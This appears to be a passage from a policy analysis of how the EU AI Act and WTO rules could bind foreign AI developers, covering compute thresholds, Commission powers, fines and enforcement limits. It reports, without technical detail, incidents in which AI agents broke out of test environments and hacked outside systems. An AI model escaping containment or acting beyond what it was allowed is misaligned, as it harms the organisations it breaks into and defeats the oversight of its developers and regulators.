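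The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States ran the scheme, partly because it demanded essentially the same programme from every country and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to certify programmes that were comparably effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the revised scheme. An AI organisation should therefore judge what a country's licensing achieves and not require a copy of the British or American statute.

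WTO rules favour product regulations that follow a relevant international standard. In 2012, in a later dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin protection agreement as the source of such a standard, because new countries could join only by invitation. Trager and colleagues would let a small group of states start the scheme and admit others later. To benefit from the WTO rule, the group would have to let every WTO member join on the same terms from the beginning.

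## The EU AI Act: binding foreign developers through access to a market

The certification scheme's import rule is only a proposal, but the EU already sets conditions on the sale of AI models to its 450 million people. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The EU has also promised to use the Act to apply the Council of Europe's convention to companies.

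### How a law made in Brussels binds a company in Hangzhou

The EU's 27 member states have agreed by treaty that its institutions may adopt regulations, which bind people and companies in every member state without a national statute. Most regulations need only a qualified majority (at least 55 percent of the governments, representing at least 65 percent of the population), so a regulation also applies in states that voted against it.

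The EU's treaties limit what such a law can cover. Most of the AI Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows laws that improve the internal market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, rests on it too. In 2000 the EU's highest court annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did little for trade between member states. A rule about who may offer a model in Europe fits Article 114 well, but a ban on training a model that nobody intends to sell would be harder to justify.

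Article 2 of the AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are established "within the Union or in a third country". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows that this includes free services supplied in the course of business. So it does not matter where the developer is incorporated or trained the model. This basis for applying the Act is mostly ordinary territorial jurisdiction, so it is easier to defend than the US rule on foreign-made chips.

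### What a large model triggers

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. If a developer in Hangzhou is training a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and plans to sell access to it in Europe, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users. A model like DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about a third of the threshold amount, would be classified this way only if the Commission designated it.

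Before the launch, the developer must appoint a representative in the EU, as the Future of Life Institute explains in a guide to the Act's enforcement. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the regulator's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Commission why. The requirement to appoint a representative doesn't apply to a smaller developer that releases its model under an open-source licence, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

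Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and offensive cyber operations among those risks. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that details these duties. For example, signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

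The Act does not require developers to get a licence or any other approval to train or launch a model, and it does not cap training compute. It also sets no figure for acceptable risk, so developers largely choose their own risk limits and then have to defend them.

The 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, changed little for these developers. They postponed the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring software, to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) adds that they introduced new prohibitions concerning sexual images made without consent and child abuse material. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the amendments extended those powers by giving the AI Office,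 the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, sole oversight of AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. These would include most popular chatbots.

### Questions, tests, orders and fines

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on developers since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents and other information under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission can ask for the model's source code and for access to the model over the internet. The Commission can therefore make remote access a condition of selling in Europe, even though it cannot send inspectors to San Francisco without American consent.

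Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the company and make the company's promises binding, unlike the promises Anthropic made to the US government in June 2026.

A panel of 60 independent experts can also prompt the Commission to act. If a majority of the panel warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

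The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets the same maximum for refusing information or access as for breaking the main rules, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for such refusals.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025, so the Commission could fine it up to about $12 billion in 2026. Most of that revenue comes from advertising, but the percentage applies to all of it. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was reportedly about $13 billion, which gives a ceiling of roughly $390 million. The ceiling for 2027 would depend on its 2026 revenue, which is likely to be much higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A fine of that size could ruin a start-up, but a well-funded laboratory with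 few sales might treat it as an ordinary business expense.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and The Next Web counted 36 in the unit that enforces the rules on the most advanced models. The European Commission says on its help pages that technical discussions with developers are its "first tool of choice" and that it reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

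### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers came almost at once, from break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July. The Commission was already discussing the break-ins with both companies before its powers took effect, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Later in August it used those powers for the first time. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies.

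In October 2026, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisation based in the EU.

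The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, cites a Commission spokesperson who said that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January. The Commission was still reading replies more than four months after the first disclosure, so it has been far slower than the US Commerce Department was in June. But its procedure lets the companies respond, and they can challenge any fine in court.

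### Does the exemption for research cover a failed test?

Some lawyers think the Commission has no case. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The agents broke out during tests, so on this reading the Act did not apply to what they did. The exemption exists so that companies and universities can experiment without a regulator checking each attempt.

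The exemption has two limits. It ends when the model goes on the market, so it would not cover a careless test of a model that Europeans could already use. It also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Anthropic believed that its agents were inside a simulation, so this second limit would fit a test with deliberate internet access better than one in which agents reached the live internet by accident.

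The Commission's best argument is probably that the developer breached the Act by selling the model in Europe without properly assessing why it, or a closely related model, had broken out of a test. Article 55 requires a developer to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but the companies could reply that Article 55 cannot apply to work that Article 2 excludes from the whole Act. An argument based on the sale could answer that objection because it would regulate the sale, which is the Act's purpose, rather than the research itself.

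Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. This may have weakened OpenAI's position, although a cautious company might notify the EU without accepting that it had to. Both developers could object that the incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August. That objection would be weaker if they sold the models later without a proper assessment.

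Even if the lawyers are right about the tests, the requests for information are probably lawful. The Commission cannot tell whether the exemption applies until it knows which models were involved, when they went on sale and what the developers did next.

The exemption protects developers who keep their models private better than those who publish them. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act may apply to academics who publish their code and models alongside a paper, on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face. The exemption may still cover a company that keeps a far more dangerous model in its laboratory.

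### Models that never go on sale

A developer could avoid the Act's duties on general-purpose models by never offering the model in Europe, because those duties apply only to models placed on the market there. The Act's coverage of complete AI systems is not limited in this way. The preamble adds that the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

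This is a serious gap if the main danger comes from models that companies use to do their own research. A laboratory in California could run thousands of copies of an unreleased model for months, and the Commission would have no clear right to ask about it. If the model had written the code or generated the training data for a chatbot on sale in Paris, the Commission might argue that the model was essential to that product. That is a reasonable reading of the preamble, but nobody has tested it. A preamble can guide the interpretation of a law but cannot create a duty by itself.

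A developer that stays out of the EU market can also shift its duties to another firm. Suppose an American developer sells a model only in the United States, and a Canadian firm builds it into a product that it sells in Germany. The Future of Life Institute thinks the Act could apply to the American developer, although this is unconfirmed. But under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the Canadian firm would take over the developer's duties if the developer had clearly excluded the EU from its licence. The Canadian firm might then have to assess a model that it had not trained and could not fully inspect.

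### Collecting a fine from abroad

Courts in every EU state can enforce the Commission's fines, so it can collect from a company with offices, bank accounts or customers' payments in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have subsidiaries in Ireland. Collecting from a developer with no assets in the EU is much harder, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to do so either.

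Clearview AI is an American company that collected photographs of faces from the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, French, Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities fined it more than €90 million in total under the EU's data protection law. Clearview had no office in the EU, maintained that European law did not apply to it, and has largely ignored the fines.

When Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek in January 2025 what it did with Italians' data, the company likewise answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of its models. The representative required by the AI Act would give the Commission a contact, but not access to the developer's money.

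Legal proceedings can also outlast the product, since an AI model may be obsolete within a year. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, as the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, within months of the rules taking effect, but did not fine it until December 2025. Google fought a €2.4 billion competition fine from 2017 until it finally lost in 2024. For a fast-moving danger, an order to restrict the model would matter more than the fine, which would mainly give the developer a reason to obey the order.

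### Pressure from Washington

The US government regards many of these rules as an attack on American companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on American chip exports for countries with digital taxes or regulations. After the Commission fined X €120 million that December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, from the United States. A heavy fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar response.

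The EU has retreated under American pressure before. In 2012 it began charging airlines for the emissions of all flights to and from its airports, a charge its highest court had already upheld. China barred its airlines from taking part without permission, and Congress gave the transport secretary the power to bar American airlines from taking part. The EU suspended the charge for most intercontinental flights that year and has never fully restored it.

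The record on technology is less discouraging. In September 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's threat, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for its conduct in online advertising. That summer, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked the EU to delay much of the AI Act for two years. The EU postponed the rules on high-risk uses, saying that technical standards were late and compliance costs were higher than expected, but kept to the timetable for the most advanced models. The EU might find US pressure harder to resist if Washington threatened to withhold chips or models.

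American export controls could also stop a developer from complying. If the Commerce Department repeated its June order, Anthropic could not lawfully let the AI Office test the model without an American licence. The Commission would then have to choose between fining a company for obeying its own government and leaving the model untested.

### Would a developer leave?

Companies have often threatened to leave Europe but have rarely done so. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later signed the code of practice. Meta warned investors in 2022 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram because of European limits on sending data to the United States. The following year regulators fined it €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop the transfers, but both services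 stayed.

OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy, a country of about 59 million people, in the spring of 2023 after an order from the Italian data protection authority. To restore the service about four weeks later, OpenAI made its privacy notices clearer and added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

Foreign developers have commercial reasons to stay in the European market. Alphabet earned 29 percent of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, nearly ten times the largest possible fine under the AI Act. Its search engine also uses its AI models, so it could not easily withdraw them and keep the rest of its European business. A company that sells only AI has less to lose in Europe, but if it left, competitors would quickly take its customers.

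Delay is a more realistic threat. In 2023 Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months late, and in 2024 it withheld some of its models from Europe. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones for several months. A European government whose hospitals and companies are waiting for better models will put some pressure on the Commission to be lenient.

Developers might also follow the rules only in Europe. When the EU required a common charging port, Apple instead put it on new iPhones worldwide from 2023, because a single design was cheaper. Software is easier to vary by country, so a developer could show a warning to Europeans but not to Americans. But it trains a model once, and the same weights usually serve both. If it tests those weights for dangerous abilities and guards them against theft to satisfy the Commission, people outside Europe benefit too.

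An order to withdraw a model would not spread in this way. The developer could comply by blocking European users while still selling the model in New York and training its successor in Texas.
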